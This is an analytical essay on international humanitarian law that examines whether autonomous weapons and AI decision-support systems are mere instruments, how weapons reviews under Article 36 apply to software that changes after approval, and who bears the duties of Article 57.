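# Technology as an Instrument in International Humanitarian Law and the Human Role in Targeting

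## The rules of targeting and the view of technology as an instrument

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting or have stopped taking part. Its rules come mainly from treaties and from customary law, which develops from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. The core treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. Additional Protocol I (1977) contains the main written rules on attacks in international armed conflict. The UN Charter governs who was right to go to war, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in a legal factsheet. IHL applies regardless of the answer, so invading and defending soldiers owe civilians the same care.

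The ICRC, a humanitarian organisation with a mandate from states under the Geneva Conventions, helped to develop many of these rules and is a leading participant in the debate on military technology. That debate has grown because armed forces now use machines for work that people used to do, such as finding targets, ranking them and sometimes striking them. The rules on attack presuppose that a person decides what to strike and answers for the decision. Lawyers have mostly treated the equipment as a tool that person uses.

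### What the law requires of an attacker

IHL permits a great deal of violence. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who are neither wounded nor surrendering, and an attack on a lawful target does not become unlawful merely because some civilians die. The ICRC describes the law as a compromise between two principles, military necessity and humanity. Necessity allows the force needed to make the enemy submit, wholly or in part, as early as possible and with the least loss of life and resources. The British Red Cross' *International humanitarian law* defines humanity as forbidding suffering, injury and destruction that no legitimate military purpose actually requires.

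Military necessity therefore limits the use of force as well as permitting it. RULAC's *International humanitarian law*, an entry in an online database on armed conflicts, traces this point to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced certain exploding bullets. They reasoned that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling soldiers is enough to do this.

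States did much of the balancing when they negotiated the rules. The British Red Cross's definition of necessity covers only force that IHL does not otherwise prohibit, so a commander cannot defend bombing a working hospital by arguing that it would shorten the war. In other cases, states left the balancing to the attacker, whose choices are governed by three duties.

Distinction requires parties to a conflict to attack only combatants and military objectives. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by nature. A school is usually protected, but it would qualify by use if enemy troops turned it into a barracks, and would normally stop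 qualifying once they moved out. Civilians likewise lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities and regain it afterwards, and soldiers gain protection by surrendering. An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one.

Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If a commander could destroy a single parked supply truck only by bringing down the occupied apartment block beside it, the commander would have to leave the truck alone. The treaty gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. The test is based on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so an attack's legality does not depend on whether it ends up harming many civilians or none.

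The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. For example, if an air force can destroy a bridge equally well at noon or at three in the morning, it should attack at three in the morning, when no commuters are crossing.

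The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) presents the three duties as presupposing human judgement about a specific context, and holds that the definitions of a combatant and a military objective cannot be reduced entirely to a quantitative formula. The ICRC is a party to the debate, since it wants states to adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons, but its point about judgement has wide support. The Group of Governmental Experts, the UN body in which states discuss these weapons, affirmed in 2019 that human judgement is essential to their lawful use. The disagreement is about how much of the work leading up to a judgement a person may hand over. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds broad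 recognition that IHL lets people rely on automated technology to inform and even implement parts of their legal assessments. It finds equally wide acceptance that this reliance has limits, but no agreement on the exact terms.

### Two kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to the ICRC's position paper, its sensors register heat, movement, shape or a radar signal, and the system strikes when the readings match a generalised target profile, such as the speed and radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The definition depends on what the weapon does, so the weapon need not contain any AI. Landmines meet the definition, as do defensive systems that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. A vehicle that merely steers itself does not. The Turkish news outlet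 Anews pointed out in a November 2026 explainer that a remotely operated drone does not meet it either if its operator still decides what to strike.

The user of such a weapon chooses a type of target, an area and a period of time, but not the particular vehicle that will pass the sensor, and probably will not know in advance when or where the strike will come. The ICRC concludes that the commander must assess, before activation, the lawfulness of every strike the weapon could carry out while active. This is manageable for a gun that defends a warship on the open sea, but much harder for a weapon that circles over a town for six hours. According to the ICRC, armed forces have so far mostly kept to the easier cases. They have typically used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and with an operator watching who can intervene, though the ICRC sees them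 starting to move away from these practices.

An AI decision-support system does not apply force. The ICRC's 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* describes tools that combine sources such as satellite images, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals, and present analyses, recommendations and predictions to the people who decide. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish several functions. These systems can flag relevant information, forecast what enemy troops will do, or recommend an action, including a target to attack. In Blanchard and Bruun's model, targeting runs from setting goals, through identifying targets and executing the mission, to assessing the results. Autonomous weapons are used in executing the mission, while decision support can in principle be used at any stage, although Blanchard and Bruun doubt that armed forces yet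 use it in earnest to set overall goals.

Suppose an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system each misidentify a farmer's lorry as a rocket launcher. The autonomous weapon fires unless something stops it. The decision-support system shows the lorry on a screen as a launcher, and harm follows only if someone accepts that identification and orders a strike. The legal difference is that decision support leaves a person formally in charge, because its recommendation has no effect until someone with the authority to attack adopts it. That person can also reject the recommendation, check it or ask for more information. There may not be time to do any of this, however, in which case the person may be formally in charge but have little real control.

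The two categories are also hard to separate in practice. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target without the operator. A crew can thus turn a decision aid into an autonomous weapon by changing a setting. Blanchard and Bruun infer that the label depends on the configuration, the rules of engagement and the command arrangements at least as much as on the hardware.

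### The instrumental view in three claims

Despite these differences, legal writing tends to describe both kinds of system as having the same relation to their users. Anna Greipl, a legal scholar interviewed about her doctoral thesis in the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Beyond the Binary* (2025), found that the dominant accounts of IHL present technology as a mere tool that serves humans. This instrumental view contains three separate claims.

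The instrumental view of technology holds that people set the purposes and devices carry them out. The ICRC relies on this claim when it objects to describing autonomous weapons as making "decisions". It argues that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, whatever the machine does afterwards.

The claim about duty is that legal obligations bind people and not the device. The ICRC states in its submission that the humans who use a system must comply with the law, and that the system has no legal obligations. Dustin Lewis, in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that international law presupposes human beings as its legal agents. The claim needs one amendment, since IHL also binds states and organised armed groups. These can act only through people, however, so the amendment does not support assigning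 duties to a machine.

The claim about control is that people can steer the device well enough for the resulting decision to be theirs. Greipl makes this assumption explicit in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). She reads IHL as assuming that the people who use a technology remain aware enough of its output, or enough in control of it, to keep their conduct within the law.

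No treaty states the three claims together. Additional Protocol I regulates the means and methods of warfare and places some duties on the people who plan or decide upon attacks, but it offers no theory of what technology is. Greipl observes that experts widely assume human beings make the legally significant decisions, though the law rarely makes this explicit. The instrumental view is therefore a reconstruction of what legal texts and writers take for granted, and it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any one of them. The ICRC, for example, asserts the claims about purpose and duty without reservation, but treats control as something that users have to secure and can lose.

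The claims also differ in what could refute them. The claim about duty is a legal rule, so no malfunction can refute it, and it will stay true until states change it. The claim about control is factual, and may hold for one weapon but not another, or for the same weapon in the desert but not in a city. The claim about purpose falls between the two, because its truth depends on how specific a purpose has to be. "Destroy the enemy's air defences" is clearly a human purpose, but "strike this lorry" is less clearly one if nobody had that lorry in mind.

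Those who think existing law suffices can answer the worry about control by treating human control of technology as a condition the law imposes, rather than a description of how technology behaves. The ICRC supplies the argument, although it wants new rules. If users cannot understand, predict or explain what an autonomous weapon will do, they are in effect firing it without knowing what it will hit, and IHL already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. Using an uncontrollable weapon would then break the law without disproving its view of technology as an instrument. This reply is strong for weapons but weaker for decision-support software, which fires nothing and may leave an officer accurately directing a missile at the wrong house. The concern there is whether officers control their own judgement, which the ban on indiscriminate weapons was not designed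 to test.

The claims are separate, so one can be false while the others are true. If an autonomous weapon keeps learning after its launch, the commander who sent it out for a human purpose remains answerable for it but may no longer be able to foresee what it will strike. Another system may behave exactly as described in its manual but use a target profile that an engineer fixed years before the war. In that case people still set the purpose, but they are not the people who launch the attack. Blanchard and Bruun note that both kinds of system can require choices like the engineer's during design and development.

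In the more ordinary case, which matters most for decision support, an officer might receive a ranked list of twenty buildings and have a minute to review each. The officer has full authority to refuse and bears the full legal duty to verify. But the software determines which buildings appear, in what order and with which supporting details, and the officer never sees the material it filtered out. If the officer approves all twenty, the law attributes to a person a decision that the software largely shaped. The ICRC calls someone in this position a "human rubber stamp". Blanchard and Bruun warn that a decision aid effectively becomes an autonomous weapon when its operator only passively approves its recommendations.

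The same software could help a different officer. The ICRC reports that commanders in some armed forces already use computerised estimates of civilian casualties as one source among several when they judge proportionality, and it accepts that careful use of AI may improve compliance with the law. An officer who has an hour to review a target, has access to the underlying images and is used to rejecting recommendations may understand the target better with the system than without it, and the decision would be that officer's own in every sense the instrumental view requires. The law assigns the same duties to both officers. When software helps to find and rank targets, do people still set the purpose of an attack, do the legal duties still apply to the people who shape it, and do those people control the system well enough for the decision to be theirs?

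## How treaties and weapons reviews treat technology

Weapons treaties regulate people's choices by limiting which equipment the parties to a conflict may use and how they may use it. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 already follows this pattern. Liu (2012), in *Categorization and legality of autonomous and remote weapons systems*, traces the modern duty to review new weapons to this declaration and notes that it is known as the first major international agreement to prohibit a specific weapon in armed conflict.

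### Limits on the choice of weapons

In the 1860s the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded on contact with a hard surface, so that soldiers could blow up ammunition wagons. A later version also exploded in soft targets such as human bodies. At Russia's invitation, states agreed not to use explosive or incendiary projectiles under 400 grams against one another. The agreement did not cover heavier artillery shells.

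The signatories also reserved the right to consult again when science produced new armaments, to reconcile the necessities of war with the laws of humanity. The ICRC (2026) counts the declaration and the later ban on blinding laser weapons among the most effective humanitarian disarmament efforts, because in both cases states acted before armed forces had widely used the weapon. States first restricted anti-personnel mines and only later prohibited them completely.

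The ICRC draws on this history to argue for early rules on autonomous weapons. One weakness of the comparison is that autonomy is a function engineers can add to many kinds of equipment. Exploding bullets and blinding lasers were single devices that a treaty could describe in a sentence, and armies had other ways of doing the same job. In a 2013 report to the UN, which the ICRC reproduces in its online casebook, Christof Heyns warned that lethal autonomous robots might be harder to restrict than other weapons because they combine several technologies, many of which have other uses. He also reported strong expert arguments for regulating intent or use instead of the technology.

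At the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907, states wrote down the general principle behind such bans. Article 22 of the Hague Regulations provides that belligerents do not have an unlimited right to adopt means of injuring the enemy. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* describes this as a basic tenet of IHL. Article 35 of Additional Protocol I extends the principle to "methods or means of warfare". A means is a thing, such as a mine, and a method is a way of using it, such as laying mines along a footpath to a well. The legal scholar Rain Liivoja similarly describes technology as both artefact and technique. An army could therefore adopt a new technology without buying anything, for instance by linking the cameras, radios and guns it already owns so that a sighting reaches a gun crew in seconds.

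Article 35 also prohibits weapons and methods that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and those whose users intend, or should expect, severe environmental damage that is both widespread and long-lasting. According to Michael Schmitt's *War, Technology and the Law of Armed Conflict*, the United States, Israel and India have not joined the treaty but accept many of its provisions as customary law. The ICRC's *Rule 70. Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury* identifies the rule on unnecessary suffering as customary law in civil wars as well as in wars between states. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that Liu quotes, the International Court of Justice called this rule one of two "cardinal" principles. The other forbids states to use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets.

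*Modern Weaponry and Warfare* points out that neither the Geneva Conventions of 1949 nor the Protocols of 1977 prohibit a specific, easily identifiable weapon. Such bans are in separate treaties. The general rules therefore apply to anything a party to a conflict might use, including inventions the drafters had not imagined. People who think existing law suffices rely heavily on this generality. It answers the complaint that autonomous weapons operate in a legal vacuum, but it leaves open how to apply a rule about suffering or distinction to software.

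### The Martens clause

States also provided for cases their treaties did not foresee. Under the Martens clause, where no agreement covers a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate at the 1899 conference, and Additional Protocol I includes a version of it.

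Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call*, part of a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons, applies the Martens Clause to these weapons, arguing that no international law specifically addresses them. It acknowledges that experts disagree about the clause's legal force. If the clause merely restates that customary law still applies, it adds nothing to the argument for a ban. If it is an independent source of law, a weapon could be unlawful because it offends humanity or public conscience, even if it complies with every other rule. Some experts instead use the clause to interpret unclear rules, in which case it would favour the more protective reading.

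Lawyers who take the instrumental view treat weapons as tools and judge them by their effects and by how people use them. If an autonomous weapon struck only enemy soldiers and caused no more suffering than a rifle, there would be little reason to object to it under the usual rules. A critic who accepts the second reading of the Martens clause could still argue that letting a machine take a life without a human judgement about that person is inhumane in itself.

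Opponents of this argument can reply that the clause covers only cases left open by other rules, and that distinction, proportionality and precautions already cover autonomous weapons. They can also ask who measures the public conscience, and whether the law of war should change with public opinion. The International Court of Justice wrote in its 1996 opinion that the clause had proved an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology, but did not settle which reading was correct. As a fallback, Human Rights Watch makes the more modest claim that the clause at least gives states factors to consider when they evaluate new weapons.

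### Technology as a way to spare civilians

Additional Protocol I also treats technology as a way to prevent harm. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing means and methods of attack. If a commander has both a large bomb and a small guided missile available, and either would destroy a radar beside a clinic, the commander should normally use the missile. Article 57 governs the choice in each attack among the lawful weapons that remain after Article 35 prohibits some for everyone.

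Nothing in the wording of this duty rules out requiring a commander to use AI. Lawyers faced much the same question when precision-guided munitions became common, and most concluded that IHL imposes no general obligation to buy or use them. But a commander who has one available, and no good military reason to save it, may have to use it in a particular attack. Much depends on the word "feasible", which states have generally taken to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, given both humanitarian and military considerations.

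AI can meet this test most easily as an additional check. Klaudia Klonowska, who researches the law on military AI, told the University of Amsterdam in a 2026 interview that armed forces use algorithms to identify schools and hospitals as well as tanks and warships. An officer with an hour before a strike on a warehouse might be able to run such a program on the drone images in two minutes. If the staff know how to use it, and tests in similar towns have shown that it often finds protected buildings that analysts overlook, leaving it switched off would be hard to defend. Arguing that software is not a "means of attack" would not help the officer, because the duty to verify the target would apply anyway.

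The argument is weaker when the machine would replace the analyst rather than assist them. According to Liu, the roboticist Ronald Arkin expects autonomous systems to comply with IHL better than soldiers do because they could combine several sensors, wait for greater certainty since they need not protect themselves, and would not feel the fear and anger that lie behind some war crimes. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey replies that better sensors do not help if the computer cannot interpret what they detect. A sensor may show that something is a human being but little else about them. A commander can have a duty to prefer the machine only if good evidence shows that it performs better than the available people in the conditions of that attack, and Arkin's general expectation does not provide that evidence.

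In the doctoral thesis *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, Klonowska (2026) finds that the effects of AI decision-support systems on compliance vary with context. Statistical errors can lead to misidentified targets and more civilian casualties, while analysis of an attack's indirect consequences can broaden what a proportionality assessment reasonably includes. For example, a program might trace how the loss of a power station would affect the water supply, which a hurried planner could miss.

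The duty also applies to each attack separately, which limits its effect when systems are fast. Suppose a headquarters used to strike 100 targets a month, 10 of them misidentified. New software halves the error rate to 5 per cent but finds so many targets that the headquarters now strikes 500 a month, 25 of them misidentified. Each attack is less likely to be a mistake, but the number of mistaken strikes has more than doubled. Klonowska raises a similar concern, saying that AI can make mistakes on a much larger scale than people because it produces targets so quickly. An officer could meet the duty to choose the most careful means in every attack without reducing the total harm.

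### What happens in a weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, breach the Protocol or another rule of international law that binds the state. The ICRC's *Draft Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of August 12, 1949* (1973) already contained an article on new weapons. During the negotiations some delegates suggested an international committee to assess weapons, but the final treaty leaves each state to judge its own.

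According to *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017), the article codifies a duty that states already had, since a government that accepts a rule in good faith must check whether its plans comply with it. The ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons* reports that some states outside the Protocol also review their weapons.

*Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* (Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann, 1987) was published a decade after the treaty and explains its articles. Most of the contributors had belonged to the ICRC's delegation at the drafting conference, which gives their account weight, but it is a scholarly work and does not bind states. Jean de Preux, who wrote the pages on Article 36, observed that remote-controlled weapons and weapons linked to sensors were automating the battlefield and leaving the soldier an ever smaller part. He warned that technology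 would destroy human beings if they let it master them. He regarded control over technology as something people had to achieve rather than take for granted, and the weapons review as one way to achieve it.

Article 36 does not prescribe a review procedure, and practice differs between states. Sweden and Norway, for example, assigned reviews to standing bodies. A review of a drone that circles over an area and attacks armoured vehicles might proceed as follows.

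The office buying the drone submits a technical description of the airframe, warhead, sensors and target-recognition software. It also describes the expected use, including the types of target, the terrain and the degree of supervision. The lawyers need both because, as the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* explains, nobody can assess a weapon in isolation from how forces will use it. The drone might pass review for use against tanks in an empty desert but fail for use in a town. The state has to consider only the drone's normal or expected use, not every way a soldier could misuse it.

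Engineers then supply test results. For a conventional shell, these would include how far it lands from the aiming point, how often the fuse fails and what injuries it causes. For target-recognition software, they should also include how often it fails to detect tanks or mistakes other vehicles for them, in rain, at dusk and when the enemy uses camouflage.

The lawyers would learn very little from a single accuracy figure. Suppose the software recognises 99 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian lorries for tanks. In a desert with 100 tanks and 100 lorries, it would flag 99 tanks and one lorry. On a road network with 10 tanks and 10,000 lorries, it would flag about 10 tanks and 100 lorries. Its error rates are the same in both places, but on the roads ten of every eleven vehicles it flags are civilian. Test results therefore support an approval only for conditions that resemble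 the test.

The lawyers next compare the weapon with the rules. The first step, according to a Chinese contribution to an ICRC blog (2019) on reviewing AI weapons, is to check whether a specific ban applies. A laser designed to cause permanent blindness would fail at once in a state that has accepted the relevant protocol. No treaty specifically bans the drone, so the lawyers would turn to the general rules. They would ask whether the warhead causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can direct the drone at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the Protocol requires. An older ICRC factsheet also encourages states to consider matters such as the weapon's effects on health and whether another weapon could achieve the same purpose.

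Lawyers reviewing a rifle can leave distinction and precautions largely to the soldier who will aim it. An autonomous weapon strikes after its user has stopped making choices, so they have to ask whether the user can comply with those rules in advance. William Boothby, a writer on weapons law whose analysis Liu discusses, thinks this can work because people can fix the time, place, objective and means of an attack before the mission, and sufficiently reliable software may restrict the strikes to military objects. Justin McClelland, another writer on weapons reviews, likewise argues that a weapon without a person in the loop is not necessarily incompatible with distinction. Both accept that the answer depends on what the system can actually do.

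The review can end in approval, rejection or approval with conditions. The lawyers might approve the drone only for attacks on armoured vehicles, in mapped areas without civilian traffic, and for no more than thirty minutes. Such conditions combine the law's two views of technology, since the state limits the weapon in order to use its precision. The treaty does not require the state to publish its reasons, so outsiders often cannot tell how demanding the review was or whether it happened.

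Reviewers can also miss a danger by examining parts separately. Sharkey, again quoted by Liu, says American military lawyers first approved the Predator drone for surveillance. When the armed forces later fitted it with Hellfire missiles, the lawyers concluded that the combination needed no new review because they had already approved both parts. Liu argues that this reasoning is inadequate for platforms that use familiar munitions in unfamiliar ways. His criticism is consistent with Article 36, which covers new methods of warfare as well as new weapons. An armed drone that can watch a village for a day gives commanders options that neither the missile nor the unarmed drone gave them.

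### Is decision-support software a weapon?

States have sometimes had to classify a weapon before they could decide whether to use it. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range nuclear forces prohibited certain ground-launched cruise missiles. Liu recounts that American officials thought the ban generally did not cover armed drones, because they were designed to return to base and could change their route. The United States nevertheless abandoned the deployment of the Harpy, an Israeli drone, for fear of breaching the treaty. The Harpy resembles a missile in that it destroys itself when it hits its target.

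Decision-support software is harder to classify because the treaties do not define "weapon", "means" or "method", and national definitions differ. Liu reports that an Australian instruction describes a weapon as an instrument of combat used to destroy, injure, defeat or threaten, and expressly includes targeting devices. A US Department of Defense working group counts a device as a weapon if it is intended to injure, damage, destroy or disable. It treats a "weapon system" as the weapon plus the components required to operate it.

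A program that ranks buildings as possible targets injures nobody, so it hardly qualifies as a weapon under the American definition. It would be part of a weapon system only if the weapon required it, and a crew can usually fire a missile without it, using coordinates from a paper map. That would change if engineers connected the program directly to a launcher and the missile could not fire without its output. The Australian phrase "targeting devices" might cover the program, although the phrase more naturally describes a laser pointer for guiding bombs than a database.

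The word "means" is more likely to cover targeting software. McClelland, in a passage that Liu adopts, reads means and methods together to include equipment that is not a weapon but has a direct impact on a force's offensive capability, such as a mine-clearing vehicle. If a vehicle that opens a path for tanks qualifies, a program that shows gunners what to shoot at should qualify too. Introducing such a program may also amount to adopting a new method of warfare. An army that once spent weeks studying each target and now reviews hundreds a day has changed the way it attacks, even if it fires the same missiles.

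Some software falls into none of these categories. A program that schedules fuel deliveries, for example, helps an army fight but does not shape any particular attack. Liu thinks the American definition rightly excludes non-violent support such as surveillance platforms. But a system can cross this boundary without any change in its equipment, as the Predator's history illustrates. A program that archives drone footage counts as support, but probably no longer does after an update that makes it highlight suspected command posts. The sensible test is whether officers will routinely use the output to decide what to attack. In doubtful cases, the ICRC advises developers and buyers to consult the state's weapons review authority instead of classifying the system themselves.

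Boothby accepts that Article 36 covers systems that do not control weapons, but he considers them unlikely to breach the relevant rules. He sees no relevant legal problem where a person still makes the prior decision about an attack. This is the instrumental view applied to procurement. But for an officer with a minute per building, Boothby's reasoning relies on the assumption that a person using the software as expected can still make their own decision, which a reviewer ought to test.

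Decision-support software remains subject to the law even if a state leaves it out of its weapons reviews. Klonowska notes that no binding treaty explicitly governs these systems, and that their lawfulness depends on existing obligations, including the rules on attack. Leaving them out matters in practice because a review authority can demand test data, question the developer and refuse approval. An officer using the software has the same duty to verify but can do none of this in the time available, and will probably assume that someone did it earlier.

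### Combatants, child soldiers, animals and agents

Some writers are dissatisfied with the category of weapon and have looked for another. Liu observes that every weapon from the arrow to the ballistic missile was a passive tool that a person directly manipulated. He places autonomous systems, and to a lesser extent remotely operated ones, somewhere between a weapon and a combatant. In his view, calling them mere weapons overlooks their influence over whether to use force and the fact that they are platforms, which carry weapons but do not themselves explode.

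Liu's argument about platforms is the weaker of the two, because bombers and warships also carry weapons, and lawyers have classified them. The US definition of a weapon system, which Liu adopts, can include a platform. He also concedes that a remotely operated system under full human control raises few new problems for IHL. His case therefore depends on autonomy, and on whether any existing category describes it better.

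Rebecca Crootof asked the same question in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018). She accepted that analogies help lawyers extend existing rules to a new technology and so reduce gaps in the law. But she concluded that every likely analogy misrepresents features that matter legally. Treating an autonomous system as a weapon understates its capacity for independent action, while comparing it to a combatant, child soldier or animal overstates that capacity.

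Combatant status is a set of privileges and protections for human beings, who can surrender, become prisoners of war and stand trial. A machine cannot benefit from humane treatment in captivity, and a court could not meaningfully punish it. Some definitions do give a superficial basis for comparing autonomous systems with combatants. Liu cites a German military manual that describes combatants as persons who may take a direct part in hostilities, for instance by performing an indispensable function in the use of a weapon system. Without the word "persons", that description might fit an autonomous system. Liu declines to classify machines as combatants because of the profound implications for IHL, and the Group of Governmental Experts agreed in 2019 that people should not anthropomorphise these weapons.

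Liu asks how a soldier could surrender to a machine if it is only a weapon, since surrender takes place between rival combatants. Iraqi soldiers effectively surrendered to an American drone during the 1991 Gulf War, but the drone had an operator who could see them, so they were surrendering to the American forces through the drone. If nobody is watching, a surrender may go unnoticed. The law can deal with this without a new category, by forbidding commanders to send a weapon that cannot recognise surrender to places where they should expect soldiers to surrender.

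The comparison between a machine and a child soldier fails because the law on child soldiers exists chiefly to protect children. States restrict their recruitment because war harms them, and this reason does not apply to machines. A similar restriction on machines would need an entirely different justification. A child soldier still seems a closer match, because a child has limited judgement and can act independently, while the adults who send the child to fight bear most of the blame.

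The comparison with animals avoids this difficulty. Armies have used dogs and horses, which act partly on their own and may behave unpredictably, and nobody thinks that a dog has legal duties. The comparison therefore supports leaving responsibility with the handler, but it offers little else because IHL has hardly any rules on animals that fight. Animals also give a poor idea of what software can do. Software can compare a vehicle with ten thousand images and share what it learns with every other copy overnight, which a patrol dog cannot do. A handler who has worked with a dog for years may also predict its behaviour better than an operator can predict that of a newly updated program.

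Comparing a machine to a legal agent, someone who acts on another's behalf, is attractive because the principal remains answerable. But a human agent accepts instructions, owes duties to the principal and can exceed the authority given. Applying that last feature to machines would be dangerous, since a commander might claim that the machine had acted outside its authority. The comparison is also difficult to apply to networks. Liu quotes the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who argues that agency in a network or swarm is distributed and that no single part controls the action. If fifty small drones jointly select a target, there may be no individual agent whose conduct a lawyer could attribute to a principal.

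Crootof adds that these comparisons all involve distinct, embodied beings, and so make it harder to imagine other forms the technology may take. This objection is especially strong for decision-support software, which has no body and may consist of several programs that exchange data. The nearest human comparison is perhaps an intelligence officer who briefs the commander. The commander can ask that officer why one house is on the list and its neighbour is not, and can judge the answer partly by the officer's record and manner, whereas a program may provide a score with nothing that corresponds to a reason.

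Both writers conclude that the law needs new rules. Liu suggests that autonomous and remote systems might form a new category, although he also thinks IHL could accommodate them if states agreed on how to classify them and assign responsibility. The failure of the analogies does not by itself show that new law is necessary. The comparisons with living beings fail largely because they introduce interests or duties that machines do not have. This is a reason to keep treating the machines as weapons and to regulate the more independent ones more strictly. States could do this by setting conditions on use, without deciding what kind of being an autonomous weapon resembles.

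### Models that change after approval

A review authority approves a particular system. This works well for a rifle, which will be essentially the same in five years as when the lawyers examined it, but AI models may change within days. Klonowska calls the continual modifying, retraining and fine-tuning of military AI "techno-legal tinkering". She interviewed military practitioners in the United States and the Netherlands and found that integrating AI is slower and harder than its promoters suggest, partly because training data rarely match battlefield conditions. Software engineers near the front already adjust prototype systems when their performance fluctuates.

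Armed forces have good reasons to update software after it has been approved. Suppose a state approves software that recognises tanks, after testing it on images of bare vehicles. The enemy then covers its tanks with netting, and the software begins to miss them. Engineers retrain it on several hundred new images, and it finds the tanks again, but it may also have started to flag market stalls with awnings, because it learned from the new images to associate fabric over a large frame with a tank. The original test set contains no netting and few awnings, so the updated software could pass the old test while performing worse in the town where soldiers are using it.

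Lawyers generally accept that a weapon needs a new review if a modification alters its function, but the example shows that this rule fits retraining badly. The system's function is still to recognise tanks, though it now makes different mistakes. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam that a small change to code can have large consequences, and that forces usually cannot test an updated AI system adequately. If she is right, the approval may apply to a version no longer in use, based on tests that nobody has been able to repeat on the updated one.

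A state could freeze the model after approval. The lawyers would then know what they had approved, but the software would become less accurate as the enemy adapted, which could harm civilians. Klonowska regards tinkering as both necessary and problematic. A state could instead review every update so that the system in use matches the one tested, but a review that takes months cannot keep up with engineers who retrain a model every week.

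As a compromise, the review authority could approve the first version of a model and let engineers retrain it within stated limits. Each version would have to pass a test on recent images from the area of use, including a minimum number of civilian objects. A new type of target, a new source of data or a move from countryside to city would require a full review. Article 36 does not prevent this, since the treaty leaves the procedure to states. But it would work only if forces could collect reliable test images during the fighting, and they often learn late, if at all, whether the software had correctly identified a building they struck.

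General-purpose models are also hard to review because lawyers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, which is easier to state for a torpedo than for a model with many uses. According to Klonowska, armed forces now use language models to develop operational plans, and they use many AI systems for tasks the systems were not specifically designed for. She also says that a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of its model in targeting showed how little AI companies knew about the intended uses of their systems. An authority that reviews such a model as an office tool may never review the version used to help plan an attack.

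The "legal" half of Klonowska's term refers to a less visible change in what commanders consider reasonable in an attack. She argues that this boundary moves as users become accustomed to a system's errors while engineers adjust it. The promise of a better version makes the current one's faults easier to accept. This claim is harder to confirm than the technical one, since interviews can show how practitioners talk about risk but not how they would have decided on attacks with other tools. If it holds, it undermines the assumption behind Article 36 that lawyers can review changing weapons against a fixed standard. The systems they approved may be shifting the standard of reasonable conduct. An engineer at the front who lowers a threshold because users complain about missed targets could alter the system and contribute to that shift in an afternoon, without submitting anything to the lawyers.

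## Who is bound by the rules of attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its most detailed duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must verify the target, choose the weapon with care and refrain from a disproportionate attack. An officer who orders a strike clearly belongs to this group, and so does a staff officer who chooses its weapon and timing. An engineer at the front who lowers a detection threshold is a harder case, because the change may affect what the software flags in hundreds of attacks that the engineer neither planned nor decided on.

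Other parts of the article do not specify who is bound. One requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Another requires the cancellation or suspension of an attack that turns out to be unlawful. States have disagreed about how far down the ranks these duties extend. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol, it accepted the detailed duties only for commanders at battalion level and above, a reservation it later withdrew. Britain declared that the duty to cancel or suspend applies only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to do so. On the British view, a corporal who sees children beside the target and has an abort switch must use it, but a technician who sees the same pictures and has no controls does not have this duty. The declarations differ over which people have the duties, but neither assigns any duties to the weapon itself.

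The US Department of Defense applies the same idea to autonomous weapons in its *Law of War Manual*. It holds that the rules on distinction and proportionality impose obligations on persons and not on weapons, since an inanimate object cannot have obligations. A weapon therefore does not have to make legal determinations, even if its sensors and software can settle factual questions, but the person using it must do so in a discriminate and proportionate way. The Department adds that this person's duty to take precautions may be greater when the weapon has more sophisticated autonomous functions. Its examples include monitoring the weapon and setting it to switch off after a certain time.

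The Department first issued the manual in June 2015. *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the 2023 notice of the third update, describes a new section on verifying targets and a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The notice also affirms that commanders may act quickly on good-faith assessments of the information they have. These rules concern what a person must believe before attacking, but they do not specify how long before the strike the person may form that belief. This timing matters a great deal for a weapon that searches for its own targets.

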